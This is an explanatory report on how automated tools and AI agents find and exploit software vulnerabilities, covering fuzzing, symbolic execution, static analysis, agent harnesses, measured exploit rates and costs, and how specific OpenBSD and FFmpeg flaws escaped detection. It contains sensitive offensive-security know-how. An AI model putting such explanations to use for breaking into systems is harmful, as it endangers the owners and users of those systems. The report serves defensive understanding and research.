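# What limits the automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities

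## What must an automated system do to break into a remote computer?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its security rules forbid, such as run instructions from a stranger. Nearly all sizable programs have some. Researchers and attackers have long searched for them with automated tools, mainly fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures. Since 2024 they have also used agents built on large language models, which can read a program's code, guess where it goes wrong and test the guess. An automated system that finds a flaw can use it to break into a remote computer only if several other conditions are met.

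### The vocabulary of flaws and attacks

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define vulnerabilities broadly. A vulnerability must be able to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product, so a flaw that lets a stranger crash a server qualifies even if nobody could use it to take over the server. An unsafe default setting usually qualifies too.

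The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier and a record in a public list. Software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and others issue these CVE records, each within an agreed area. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) counted 89,749 records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025.

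A CVE record is evidence that someone disclosed a flaw, but not that anyone has used it in an attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have used or tried to use, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw enters the catalogue when it has a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of use in a real attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. Failed attempts count, including attacks on a honeypot (a decoy machine for attracting intruders), but scanning and security research do not. A listing therefore does not mean that anyone got in, and the catalogue misses attacks that nobody noticed.

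A proof of concept is an input that shows a vulnerability is real, often by crashing the program. An exploit uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) used automatic checks to distinguish the two when testing Anthropic's AI models on Firefox's JavaScript engine. A proof of concept had to crash the old version of the engine but not the repaired one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript code has no permitted way to open, which proves that the attacker's own instructions are running. Other sources define the terms differently. CISA uses "proof of concept" for code that would allow exploitation, while Lbath and colleagues use "proof of vulnerability" for a category that may include working exploits. Counts of "confirmed" flaws are therefore comparable only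 if the sources counted the same thing.

Exploits also differ in the access they give an attacker. Remote code execution lets an attacker run their own instructions on a machine over the network. Local privilege escalation lets an attacker with an ordinary account on a machine gain full control of it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no fix, because the software's maintainers do not know about it or have not yet repaired it. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that many machines have not yet installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given machine installing it. N-days are still dangerous because the fix itself helps attackers, who can compare the program before and after the change to find the flaw. WannaCry, the worm that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix, by Xiao and colleagues'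 count.

### From a target to a way in

Attackers and defenders both begin by picking a program to examine, finding a suspected flaw in it and confirming that the flaw is real. A defender then reports the flaw. In the sequence that Lbath and colleagues describe, the maintainer assesses the report, then writes and releases a patch, which the operators of individual machines install.

An attacker has other things to do after confirmation:

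- reach the flaw over the network;
- get past the mitigations, which are protections that leave a flaw in place but make it harder or impossible to exploit;
- find machines that still run the faulty version;
- act before somebody repairs them.

Later sections cover each of these stages. Xiao and colleagues also mention delivering the exploit and evading detection, which take time and resources even after the attacker has finished the exploit.

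Published cases show that a real vulnerability can fail to become a break-in at any stage. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an Anthropic model to search for zero-days, mostly in open-source programs. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old mistake in the code that handles network connections. An attacker could use it to crash machines repeatedly over the internet, but not to get inside them. In FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that lets a malicious file write a few bytes to the wrong place in memory. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be challenging to turn that into a working exploit. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware,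 but could not produce a working exploit for it. The only one of the four flaws that provided a way in from the network was in FreeBSD's file-sharing server, where the model wrote an exploit that gave full control of the machine to people with no account on it.

CVSS, the standard scoring system for severity, has long had a field for where the attacker has to be, which is separate from how much damage the flaw allows. NIST's *CVSS Tutorial*, which covers an older version, distinguishes flaws exploitable only with physical access or a local account from flaws in software that is open to the network. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the parts of version 4, which include separate fields for the attacker's position, the privileges the attacker must already hold, and whether a user has to do something, such as open a page. Position and privileges need separate fields because some flaws are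 open to network traffic but usable only after logging in. For a break-in by a stranger, "remotely reachable" means reachable over the network without an account.

A local privilege escalation flaw fails that test because the attacker must already be running code on the machine under some account to use it. Xiao and colleagues gave models 21 recently patched local flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave a low-privilege user full control. Those exploits cannot by themselves break into a machine where the attacker has no foothold.

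Local flaws become valuable as the second step in a chain of exploits. Exposed programs often run under restricted accounts or in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. An attacker who gains remote code execution can then run instructions but can't reach most of the machine without exploiting a local flaw. A stolen password can also provide the first step. Carlini and colleagues report a browser exploit in which Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Long chains are fragile because a vendor's fix for any one flaw will usually stop the exploit from working until the attacker finds a substitute.

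### Multiplying the stages

The stages combine roughly like a product of fractions. Let F be the number of flaws that a search finds, r the share of them that a stranger can reach, e the share of the reachable ones that an attacker can exploit, and u the share of those still unpatched on machines that matter. The number of usable flaws is then

F × r × e × u

In a hypothetical example, a search finds 1,000 flaws. Someone without an account can reach 10% of them, or 100. An attacker can exploit 20% of those, or 20, and half of the 20 are still unpatched on the systems that matter, which leaves 10.

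Now suppose the attacker can exploit every reachable flaw. The number of usable flaws rises from ten to 50, and further skill at writing exploits cannot raise it, because only 100 flaws were reachable and defenders had patched half of them. Since a fraction cannot exceed one, perfecting a stage multiplies the result by at most one divided by that stage's current fraction, which is ten for reach, five for exploitation and two for patching. The number of flaws found is limited only by how many the software contains. With the original fractions, doubling it to 2,000 yields 20 usable flaws, but if defenders meanwhile cut the unpatched share from a half to a tenth, the attacker is left with four, fewer than the original ten.

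Ten out of 1,000 is not reassuring for defenders, since an attacker who wants one particular machine needs only one flaw that works on it. The formula also ignores how many machines run the flawed program, so a flaw in a program on a million computers counts the same as one in a program on forty.

Researchers have measured some of these fractions, which vary widely with the starting set. Of 18 patched Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 and an exploit for 8 (44%). Of the 21 Windows flaws, it produced a proof of concept for 18 and an exploit for 8 (38%). Carlini and colleagues ran the same model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. The runs produced 595 crashes in the two mildest grades of a five-grade scale, a handful in the next two, and ten complete takeovers of the program's control flow, or about one for every 60 mild crashes.

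The gap probably arises largely because the studies used different denominators. Xiao and colleagues started from flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had already recognised as security problems, gave the model the patch to study, and allowed three attempts at each step. Carlini and colleagues started from entry points that might hold no serious flaw. Neither result gives a value of e that can be applied to servers on the internet, because the Windows flaws were local and the Firefox tests ran the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, whose sandbox a real attacker would also have to escape.

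The fractions also aren't independent. In the worked example, e is the share of *reachable* flaws that an attacker can exploit, which may be quite different from the exploitable share of all flaws. Measuring each share over all flaws and multiplying them would probably give the wrong answer, and it isn't obvious whether that answer would be too high or too low.

Attackers raise the yield by choosing where to look. Carlini and colleagues had the model rank every file in a program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. The agents started with the highest-ranked files. To continue the example with invented numbers, a directed search might find only 200 flaws, but with 60% of them reachable. If the other fractions stayed the same, 12 flaws would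 be usable, more than the undirected search got out of 1,000.

Defenders also choose which flaws to fix first. In June CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to rank their repairs by how exposed the system is, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit and how much control it gives them. A flaw meets the automation criterion if an adversary can automate every step, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. An attacker would pick flaws by much the same criteria. If agencies follow the order, the unpatched share will therefore fall fastest among the flaws that survive all the other stages, and an average patching rate will overstate how many flaws the attacker can still use. Past scrutiny also leaves attackers fewer flaws, and Carlini and colleagues note that almost all the trivial ones are already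 gone from critical, frequently audited software.

### Impossible, too expensive or too slow

An attacker can fail at any of these stages because success is impossible, too expensive or too slow. Better automation helps only with the last two, by reducing the cost and time required.

No search can find a flaw that a program does not have, and no attacker can send input directly to a service that accepts no connections from outside. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also points to two mathematical results, the halting problem and Rice's theorem. They imply that no algorithm, including an AI model, can decide for every possible program whether some path through it leads to an exploitable state. These results rule out only a method that is always right about all programs, so they do not protect any particular program from an attacker, who needs just one flaw and can miss the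 rest. They matter more to defenders who want assurance that no flaw remains, though it is sometimes possible to prove that a specific program is free of a specific kind of flaw.

Repeated failure to exploit a flaw does not prove that the flaw can't be exploited. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment.

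Cost is the easier limit to measure. The search that found the OpenBSD crash took a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be, so the cost of the whole search is the fairer figure. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Cost stops only attackers who cannot or will not pay, and this limit weakens whenever the price falls.

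Time is different because someone else sets the deadline. An exploit that takes sixty days to build is useless against a machine whose owner installs the fix after thirty, however little the exploit cost. Money can shorten some of the work, since a thousand agents can search in parallel, and to that extent a limit on time is a limit on cost. But the attacker cannot pay to delay the fix. An attacker using an n-day can see that the fix is out and guess how quickly people will install it, while one using a zero-day has no such date to work from, because someone else may find and report the same flaw at any time.

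## How do automated systems search for vulnerabilities, and what can they not detect?

An automated search that runs a program can miss a flaw because it never produces an input that triggers the flaw, or because it triggers the flaw without detecting it. Fuzzers and constraint solvers deal almost entirely with the first problem. AI agents have made progress on both, but that progress is much easier to check when the flaw makes the program crash.

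### Fuzzing

In 1988 Barton Miller's students at the University of Wisconsin fed random characters to common Unix programs and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Most fuzzers today are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the code each input causes the program to run. AFL++, a widely used one, works in a loop:

1. Take an input from a collection, which starts with a few valid examples (ordinary images, say, for an image library).
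2. Change it at random, for instance by flipping bits or deleting a block of data.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which branches of the code it takes.
4. If the program crashes, save the input as a finding. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the collection.

A fuzzer builds on earlier progress by keeping the inputs that reach new code. When an input gets past one check, the fuzzer uses it as the starting point for finding inputs that get past the next, without needing information about what either check is for.

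This works badly when a check is all or nothing. Suppose a program reads a 32-bit number from a file and continues only if it equals one particular value. A random number passes about once in 2^32, or 4.3 billion, tries. At 10,000 runs a second that takes five days on average, which is tolerable, but a 64-bit check would take 58 million years. Fuzzer developers partly solve this by splitting the 32-bit comparison into four one-byte comparisons. A random byte passes each of those about once in 256 tries, and the fuzzer keeps every partial success, so it needs only about 1,000 tries (4 × 256) aimed at the right bytes.

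Fuzzing works poorly on file formats that include a checksum, a number computed from the whole file to reveal damage. Changing any byte changes the correct checksum, so the program rejects nearly every file the fuzzer makes unless a tester disables the check or programs the fuzzer to recompute the checksum.

Reaching the faulty code may also not trigger the flaw, because many flaws need particular values to be present at that moment. *AIJon* (2026) describes an attempt to address this by having a language model annotate programs with hints about what else the fuzzer should count as progress. The fuzzer ran the code containing one known flaw 4 million times before triggering it. After 24 hours with the hints, it had run that code almost 64 million times, mostly after finding the flaw. Overall, fuzzing with the hints was not strictly better than plain AFL++.

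### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution works out inputs algebraically instead of guessing them. The engine steps through the program, treating each input as an unknown. At every branch it records the condition for going each way, and a constraint solver looks for values that satisfy all the conditions along a path. If a program continues only when 3x + 5 = 20,000, a fuzzer trying random 32-bit values of x has a one in 4.3 billion chance of success on each try, while a solver returns x = 6,665 immediately. The solver can also check whether any input that follows the path would make the program read past the end of an array. It either finds such an input or shows that none exists on that path.

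Large programs have too many paths to explore. A program with n branches that do not depend on each other has up to 2^n paths, which is about a billion for 30 branches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. A loop that repeats as often as the input specifies adds a path for every possible number of repetitions. Real branches often depend on each other, which rules out many combinations, but in a large program too many usually remain. Some conditions are also too hard for the solver to solve. For example, cryptographic hash functions are designed so that nobody can work backwards from the output to the input.

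Path explosion rules out checking every path in a large program, but testers can still find flaws on paths they have good reason to try. They often use a solver just to get a fuzzer past a check where it has stalled.

### Static analysis and Rice's theorem

Static analysers examine code without running it, so they can inspect code that no test reaches. Some look for common programming mistakes. Others trace data from the places where an outsider can supply it, such as a web form, to the places where it could do harm, such as a database command, and warn if nothing along the way makes it safe. Many of the warnings are false, because the analyser often cannot determine whether the program could ever follow the path it flagged.

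*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes how a pattern broad enough to match the same mistake in differently written code produces many false alarms, while a precise one misses the mistake when it recurs in another form. AI agents can reduce the burden of false alarms by investigating each warning in the surrounding code. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) compares three agent frameworks that do this.

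No analyser can avoid errors altogether, because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever write outside its own memory. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program. For any P, a programmer could build a new program that runs P inside a sealed simulation and then, if P finishes, deliberately writes outside its own memory. The new program would write outside its memory exactly when P finishes, so checking it for that error would reveal whether P finishes.

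So every analyser must, on some programs, raise a false alarm, miss a flaw or fail to give an answer. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, which a checker could in principle enumerate, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 of them. The theorem does not establish how often these failures occur in the programs people write.

Proofs about individual programs remain possible. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the small test programs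 through which fuzzers feed input to a library, and show that none of these will crash, cause a memory error or fail one of its own internal checks.

The limit on attackers is absolute, but only within that narrow scope. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 MB on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. A library that never crashes can also still send private data to the wrong person. Lbath and colleagues note that earlier systems with formal proofs have failed mostly where they interact with unproved code.

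### Agents that read the code

In early 2024, language models mostly did single steps in a process that people had designed, such as writing the test programs that a fuzzer needs. By mid-2025, according to Lbath and colleagues, agents could search a given target and confirm their findings without help. An early example was XBOW, an agent that submitted reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. The companies judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine.

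Carlini and colleagues published a simple harness for Mythos Preview. Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment that has no internet connection and holds the program and its source code. Its instructions are about a paragraph long and amount to a request to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses what might be wrong, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging output or attaching a debugger if that helps. It repeats this as needed, then either reports that there is no bug or writes a report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the bug.

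The harness coordinates many agents running this loop. Each file's ranking from 1 to 5 determines when agents examine it. Each agent focuses on a different file, because many copies with the same instructions might otherwise report the same flaw hundreds of times. Finally, a new agent checks whether the flaw in each report is "real and interesting". This removes reports that are technically correct but describe a minor problem that one user in a million might encounter.

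An agent of this kind can easily pass the 32-bit check that holds up a fuzzer, because it can read the required value in the source code. It avoids path explosion by choosing only a few paths that look suspicious, so its search has no guaranteed coverage. If it reports no bug, it may have examined the right line and drawn the wrong conclusion, whereas a fuzzer that finds nothing at least leaves its operator a record of which code ran.

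Another approach starts from bugs that people have already fixed. Park and Yun's system, AFuzz, works out the root cause of an old bug, suggests other places in the code where the same cause might apply, and writes a test for each. They ran it on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. One of the old bugs was in a V8 compiler that stored a count in 16 bits, so a count above 65,535 turned into a small number that later stages treated as correct. AFuzz found the same mistake in a different V8 compiler, where a program in another language, WebAssembly, triggered it. A fuzzer that mutated the old JavaScript test would have been very unlikely to find it, and a pattern-matching tool would have had to match two pieces of code that look quite different. Google's own agent, Big Sleep, had found the original bug, but the variant went unnoticed until AFuzz found it.

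In AFuzz, agents that start from similar bugs propose similar ideas, which wastes effort, so the system records every combination of location and hypothesis it has tried and skips repeats. In one month it worked through about 750 of 3,146 old bugs before the budget ran out. AFuzz split the work among four specialised agents, but a single agent that divided up the task itself did about as well. The Mythos Preview harness is also simple, which together with this result suggests that progress depends mainly on the model and much less on the scaffolding around it, at least when the source code is available.

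The same basic loop works on very different kinds of software. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) applied one iterative agent workflow to Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, the kernel of Apple's operating systems, firmware and web applications. Earlier tools needed an expert in each type of target.

How well an agent finds vulnerabilities depends heavily on whether it can run the program. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) gave six general-purpose models from early 2026 one function at a time and asked whether each was vulnerable. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. Dahiya and colleagues build specialised security models, which they recommend as the alternative. A model that can't run the code can only guess from the text. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes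 a system that addresses this problem by having agents pick out code whose logic looks suspicious, then using fuzzing to help produce an input that triggers the flaw.

Reports from agents that can test their guesses are correct far more often. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos Preview findings they assessed, according to Lbath and colleagues, and on one production codebase, 94.5% of the reports from a published harness using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, were correct. These figures measure only the share of reported flaws that are real. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in any large program, so the share that agents find is unknown, and Lbath and colleagues did not try to grade agents on it.

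### How two old flaws escaped

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, both in code that experts had examined closely. Carlini and colleagues explain the flaws in enough detail to show why they survived so long.

The OpenBSD flaw is in how the operating system handles TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use. TCP numbers the bytes that one computer sends to another. The receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and the sender keeps a list of the holes so that it can resend the missing bytes. OpenBSD checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that was harmless by itself.

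Further on, a branch of the code could delete the only hole in the list and then try to attach a new hole to the deleted one, which crashes the machine. This could happen only if the start of the range was at or below one number and also above a higher one. Those conditions seem contradictory, but both comparisons could come out true because TCP's numbers have 32 bits and wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum. OpenBSD compared two numbers by subtracting them, which works only if they are reasonably close together. It didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose a value far enough from the other two numbers to satisfy both conditions.

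A reviewer could reasonably have dismissed the missing check as harmless without knowing about the dangerous branch, or dismissed the branch as unreachable without knowing about the missing check. A fuzzer would have had to bring a live connection into the right state and then send a value from the right distant range, with little new coverage to indicate progress.

FFmpeg's flaw is in its decoder for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. A table in the decoder records which slice each block of pixels belongs to. Each entry in the table has 16 bits, but the counter that numbers the slices has 32. Before decoding, the program fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice yet". If a frame has enough slices for one to be numbered 65,535, the decoder treats an empty entry as a neighbouring block in the same slice and writes outside its memory. Programmers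 introduced the underlying mistake in 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 made it dangerous.

FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, and a memory-error detector would have caught this write the first time it happened. But ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, and coverage feedback doesn't steer a fuzzer that starts from such video toward adding tens of thousands more. Decoding the two-thousandth slice runs the same code as decoding the thousandth, so the longer input doesn't register as new. Someone reading the code can see, without producing any video, that the two uses of 65,535 collide.

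A fuzzer could in principle have found either flaw. For example, a tester who suspected the slice counter could have written a fuzzer that generates frames with huge numbers of slices. Nothing directed the older tools to those inputs, but an agent that understands the code can identify them as worth trying.

### The bug oracle problem

A bug oracle is an automatic test for whether a program has misbehaved. Memory errors have excellent oracles, such as AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program's memory accesses and stops the program at the first illegal one. It works without any information about the program's purpose, because no program should write outside its own memory. When Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found, all of them were real. They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are so easy to verify, so their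 published examples over-represent the kinds of bugs that machines can check.

Even a good oracle can understate the severity of a bug. In 2024 the fuzzer Syzkaller found an error in the Linux kernel and labelled it an illegal read, because the detector reports only the first bad access. The kernel then wrote to the same invalid memory location, and an illegal write is far more useful to an attacker than an illegal read.

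A login bypass breaks no mechanical rule. The server receives a request, runs valid code and returns a page, as it does for legitimate users. Only someone who knows that the page was meant to be private can tell that the program failed. In another of Carlini and colleagues' examples, the Linux kernel was deliberately written to reveal one of its internal memory addresses to ordinary programs, which undermined a protection that depends on keeping such addresses secret.

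Testers can write the missing oracles by hand. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes 495 handwritten oracles for 13 Android applications. One of these applications, Home Assistant, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives home, so one oracle checks whether anything except the Home Assistant app has changed the phone's recorded location. An agent found a previously unreported flaw that lets any other app on the phone do this. The oracle detected the flaw, although the people who wrote it did not know the flaw existed, because it checks for a forbidden result regardless of how that result is produced.

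The study also included generic checks, which test whether an application crashes, leaks planted secrets, or allows planted records to be changed. These ran only in the tests where the attacker had a malicious app on the victim's phone. Agents broke some security rule in 80 of those runs, and the generic checks caught none of them. Only checks written for the particular application detected the agents' successes, both in these tests and in the remote ones. This is fairly strong evidence that generic checks miss most security failures in such software, though 13 applications is a small sample and the agents may have aimed for the kinds of flaw they expected to find.

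Documentation can sometimes supply the oracle. *ToFu* (2026) presents a fuzzer for the tools that language models call, such as a function that reads files from a given folder. A language model uses the description of each tool's purpose to choose which checks apply, and ordinary code then decides whether the tool has done something it shouldn't, such as opening a file outside the folder. The fuzzer found 253 verified bugs across 343 tools, including ways to reach forbidden files and get around restrictions on commands, which a fuzzer that only looks for crashes cannot recognise. The approach depends on the description being correct and complete.

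AI agents go further by inferring the intention from the code. Mythos Preview can tell that a login function exists to admit only authorised users, and Carlini and colleagues report that it found several complete bypasses, including some that let a stranger become an administrator. They add that they cannot confirm logic flaws with the near-perfect reliability they have for memory errors. An agent may still be able to demonstrate a bypass by logging in without a password, but whether that counts as a flaw depends on what the designers intended. The intention is obvious for a login page, but if a file-sharing service lets anyone with a link open a document, that may be a flaw or the product's main feature. More computing cannot settle which it is if nobody has written down the intention.

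Attackers have an easier task because they only need to know whether a behaviour gets them something they want, such as another customer's records, and not whether it was intended. The secret file that Xiao and colleagues used to confirm exploits is an oracle of this type. But attackers still have to understand the application well enough to know what is worth having. Someone who doesn't know about the door would see no value in forging a phone's location.

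### Source code, a binary or only a remote service

Most of the successes so far involved source code. Vendors of commercial software usually ship only a binary, a file of machine instructions without the names and comments that help a reader. Mythos Preview first reconstructs plausible source code from the binary. Carlini and colleagues then gave agents both versions and told them to search the reconstruction and check their ideas against the binary. The agents found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that would let an attacker take servers down remotely. As of April 2026, vendors had not fixed any of these flaws, so the details were not public.

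*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) reports 39 zero-days in Windows, 31 in system services and eight in kernel drivers. Its system, SLYP, gives an agent tools for exploring binaries and watching them run in a debugger. General-purpose coding agents were nearly as good as SLYP at spotting flaws but struggled to confirm them with a working proof of concept. They became competitive at that too once they had SLYP's tools, which others can copy, so their difficulty was largely due to a lack of tools.

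Zhang and colleagues measured how much access to source code helps. Five agents attacked each of 13 Android applications with only the file that users install, which the developers' tools had scrambled to make it harder to read, and then again with the source code as well. They broke a security rule in 28.8% of cases without the source and 32.8% with it. The gap is wider for distinct flaws, of which the agents found 12 without the source and 17 with it. The comparison probably understates the value of source code in general, because Android files keep more of a program's structure than ordinary machine code does. The applications are also all open source, so the models may have seen some of the code in training.

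A searcher has much less information about a remote service, with no code to read, no coverage to measure and no memory-error detector to attach. The searcher sees only what the server returns, so a crash may look like a dropped connection. Each attempt also has to cross the network. At 100 requests a second, trying every value of a 32-bit number takes about 500 days, and somebody may notice the requests long before the search finishes.

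Dahiya and colleagues built five web applications with 118 known flaws and let agents probe them from outside, with ordinary user accounts. Anthropic's Claude Code found 17 of the flaws when told only to test the site, and 36 when it also had a browser and a professional testing tool. (The paper's abstract gives lower percentages, which do not match its counts for each application.) Claude Code found 83 when given detailed procedures for each type of flaw, such as logging in as two users and comparing what each can see. The team wrote both the applications and the procedures, so the last result may not hold for other sites. The jump from 36 to 83 still suggests that the agent missed many of the flaws at first because it did not work systematically, which later models or better harnesses could improve.

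The remote tests in *MobileCybench* were harder. The attacker had a low-privilege account on the application's server and, at the lower level of access, only the scrambled phone app to work from. All five agents succeeded against only the same two of the 12 applications. Each run was limited to two hours and one submission. Agents can do better against live systems with more time. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems over days to weeks.

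If a server runs open-source software, or a commercial product that anyone can buy or download, an attacker can often study a private copy with every tool available and contact the real machine only when the exploit is ready. Keeping a commercial product's source code secret therefore delays the attacker only modestly. Software that an organisation wrote for itself and runs only on its own servers is harder to study, because outsiders have no copy unless one leaks. But it has usually had fewer expert reviewers, so it may contain flaws that are easier to find by probing from outside.

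## What have automated searches found, and at what cost?

Fuzzers had found tens of thousands of bugs in widely used software before language models could find any on their own. Since 2016 Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2021 study of 23,907 bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz. Syzbot, which continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, reported 8,387 bugs between 2019 and 2023. Many of these bugs were plain crashes of no use to an attacker. People also still had to write the test programs and work out what each crash meant, jobs that later projects tried to automate.

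### Contests and early agents, 2016 to 2025

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, patch its own copies and exploit the flaws in its opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. The whole process from discovery to repair could already run unattended, but only in a very simple setting. The programs were small and ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the operating system), compared with more than 300 in Linux. Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last of 15.

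Google's Big Sleep, an agent built on a language model, found its first publicly reported flaw in 2024, in the database engine SQLite. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the changes had not fixed. It found a memory error, which the developers repaired the same day, before the faulty code reached an official release. The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time. By October 2026, Google's public tracker listed 87 of Big Sleep's reports.

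DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task, meaning per assignment from the organisers rather than per flaw found. In June 2026 the security firm RunSybil reported that it had reproduced top results from the contest for $600, using generally available models.

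Lbath and colleagues treat planted flaws only as benchmark evidence, because the organisers chose them for the competition. The 18 real flaws are better evidence, and so are the later results from FuzzingBrain, which grew out of one finalist's system and had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects by February 2026.

XBOW, the agent whose reports on HackerOne were genuine 72% of the time, searched companies' live systems and had submitted 1,060 reports by June 2025. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before sending them, so the 72% measures the agent and its reviewers together. If XBOW is excluded because of this review, Lbath and colleagues date the first competent unattended search to August 2025, when a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported.

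### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source maintainers access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity beyond the handful they described. Outsiders could not check this at the time, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the findings and publishing the rest would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. These reveal nothing about the reports' contents, but once a report is public, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that the report existed when the fingerprint was published.

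The model initially assigned the severity ratings. Contractors examined 198 of the reports by hand, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to estimate that there were more than a thousand further critical flaws, which holds only if the unexamined reports resemble the 198.

Better evidence came in May, with the first Glasswing update. By then, outside firms had assessed 1,752 findings and confirmed 90.6% of them, or about 1,590, as real vulnerabilities. Many were in code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. This is the largest independently checked set of AI findings to date, and it mostly settles whether the flaws are real, but not how many were found because of a better model.

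Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises the possibility that much of Glasswing's results was due to money. The project came with up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Epoch AI also mentions the startup AISLE's claim that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. This is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it. Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data over the internet, is a better test. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

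Carlini and colleagues' test bears on this dispute because it held the number of attempts fixed, giving Mythos Preview and two earlier Anthropic models one run at each of the same roughly 7,000 entry points. The earlier models each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595. The newer model therefore found a bit more than twice as many mild crashes per attempt, though perhaps not per dollar, because a run of a larger model may cost more. This suggests that both explanations are partly right. A doubling per attempt is a real improvement, but it is too small to account for a sudden jump to thousands of severe findings without a lot of extra searching.

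### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model, built for security work, on the Linux kernel. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes five stages:

1. Agents pick out security-relevant parts of the kernel that low-privileged users can reach, and look for candidate flaws there.
2. Other agents try to reproduce each candidate in an isolated environment and keep the evidence.
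3. Agents test whether the reproduced flaws allow someone to read secret data or gain full control, and write an exploit if so.
4. Agents write a patch.
5. Security researchers review the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity before anyone reports the flaw.

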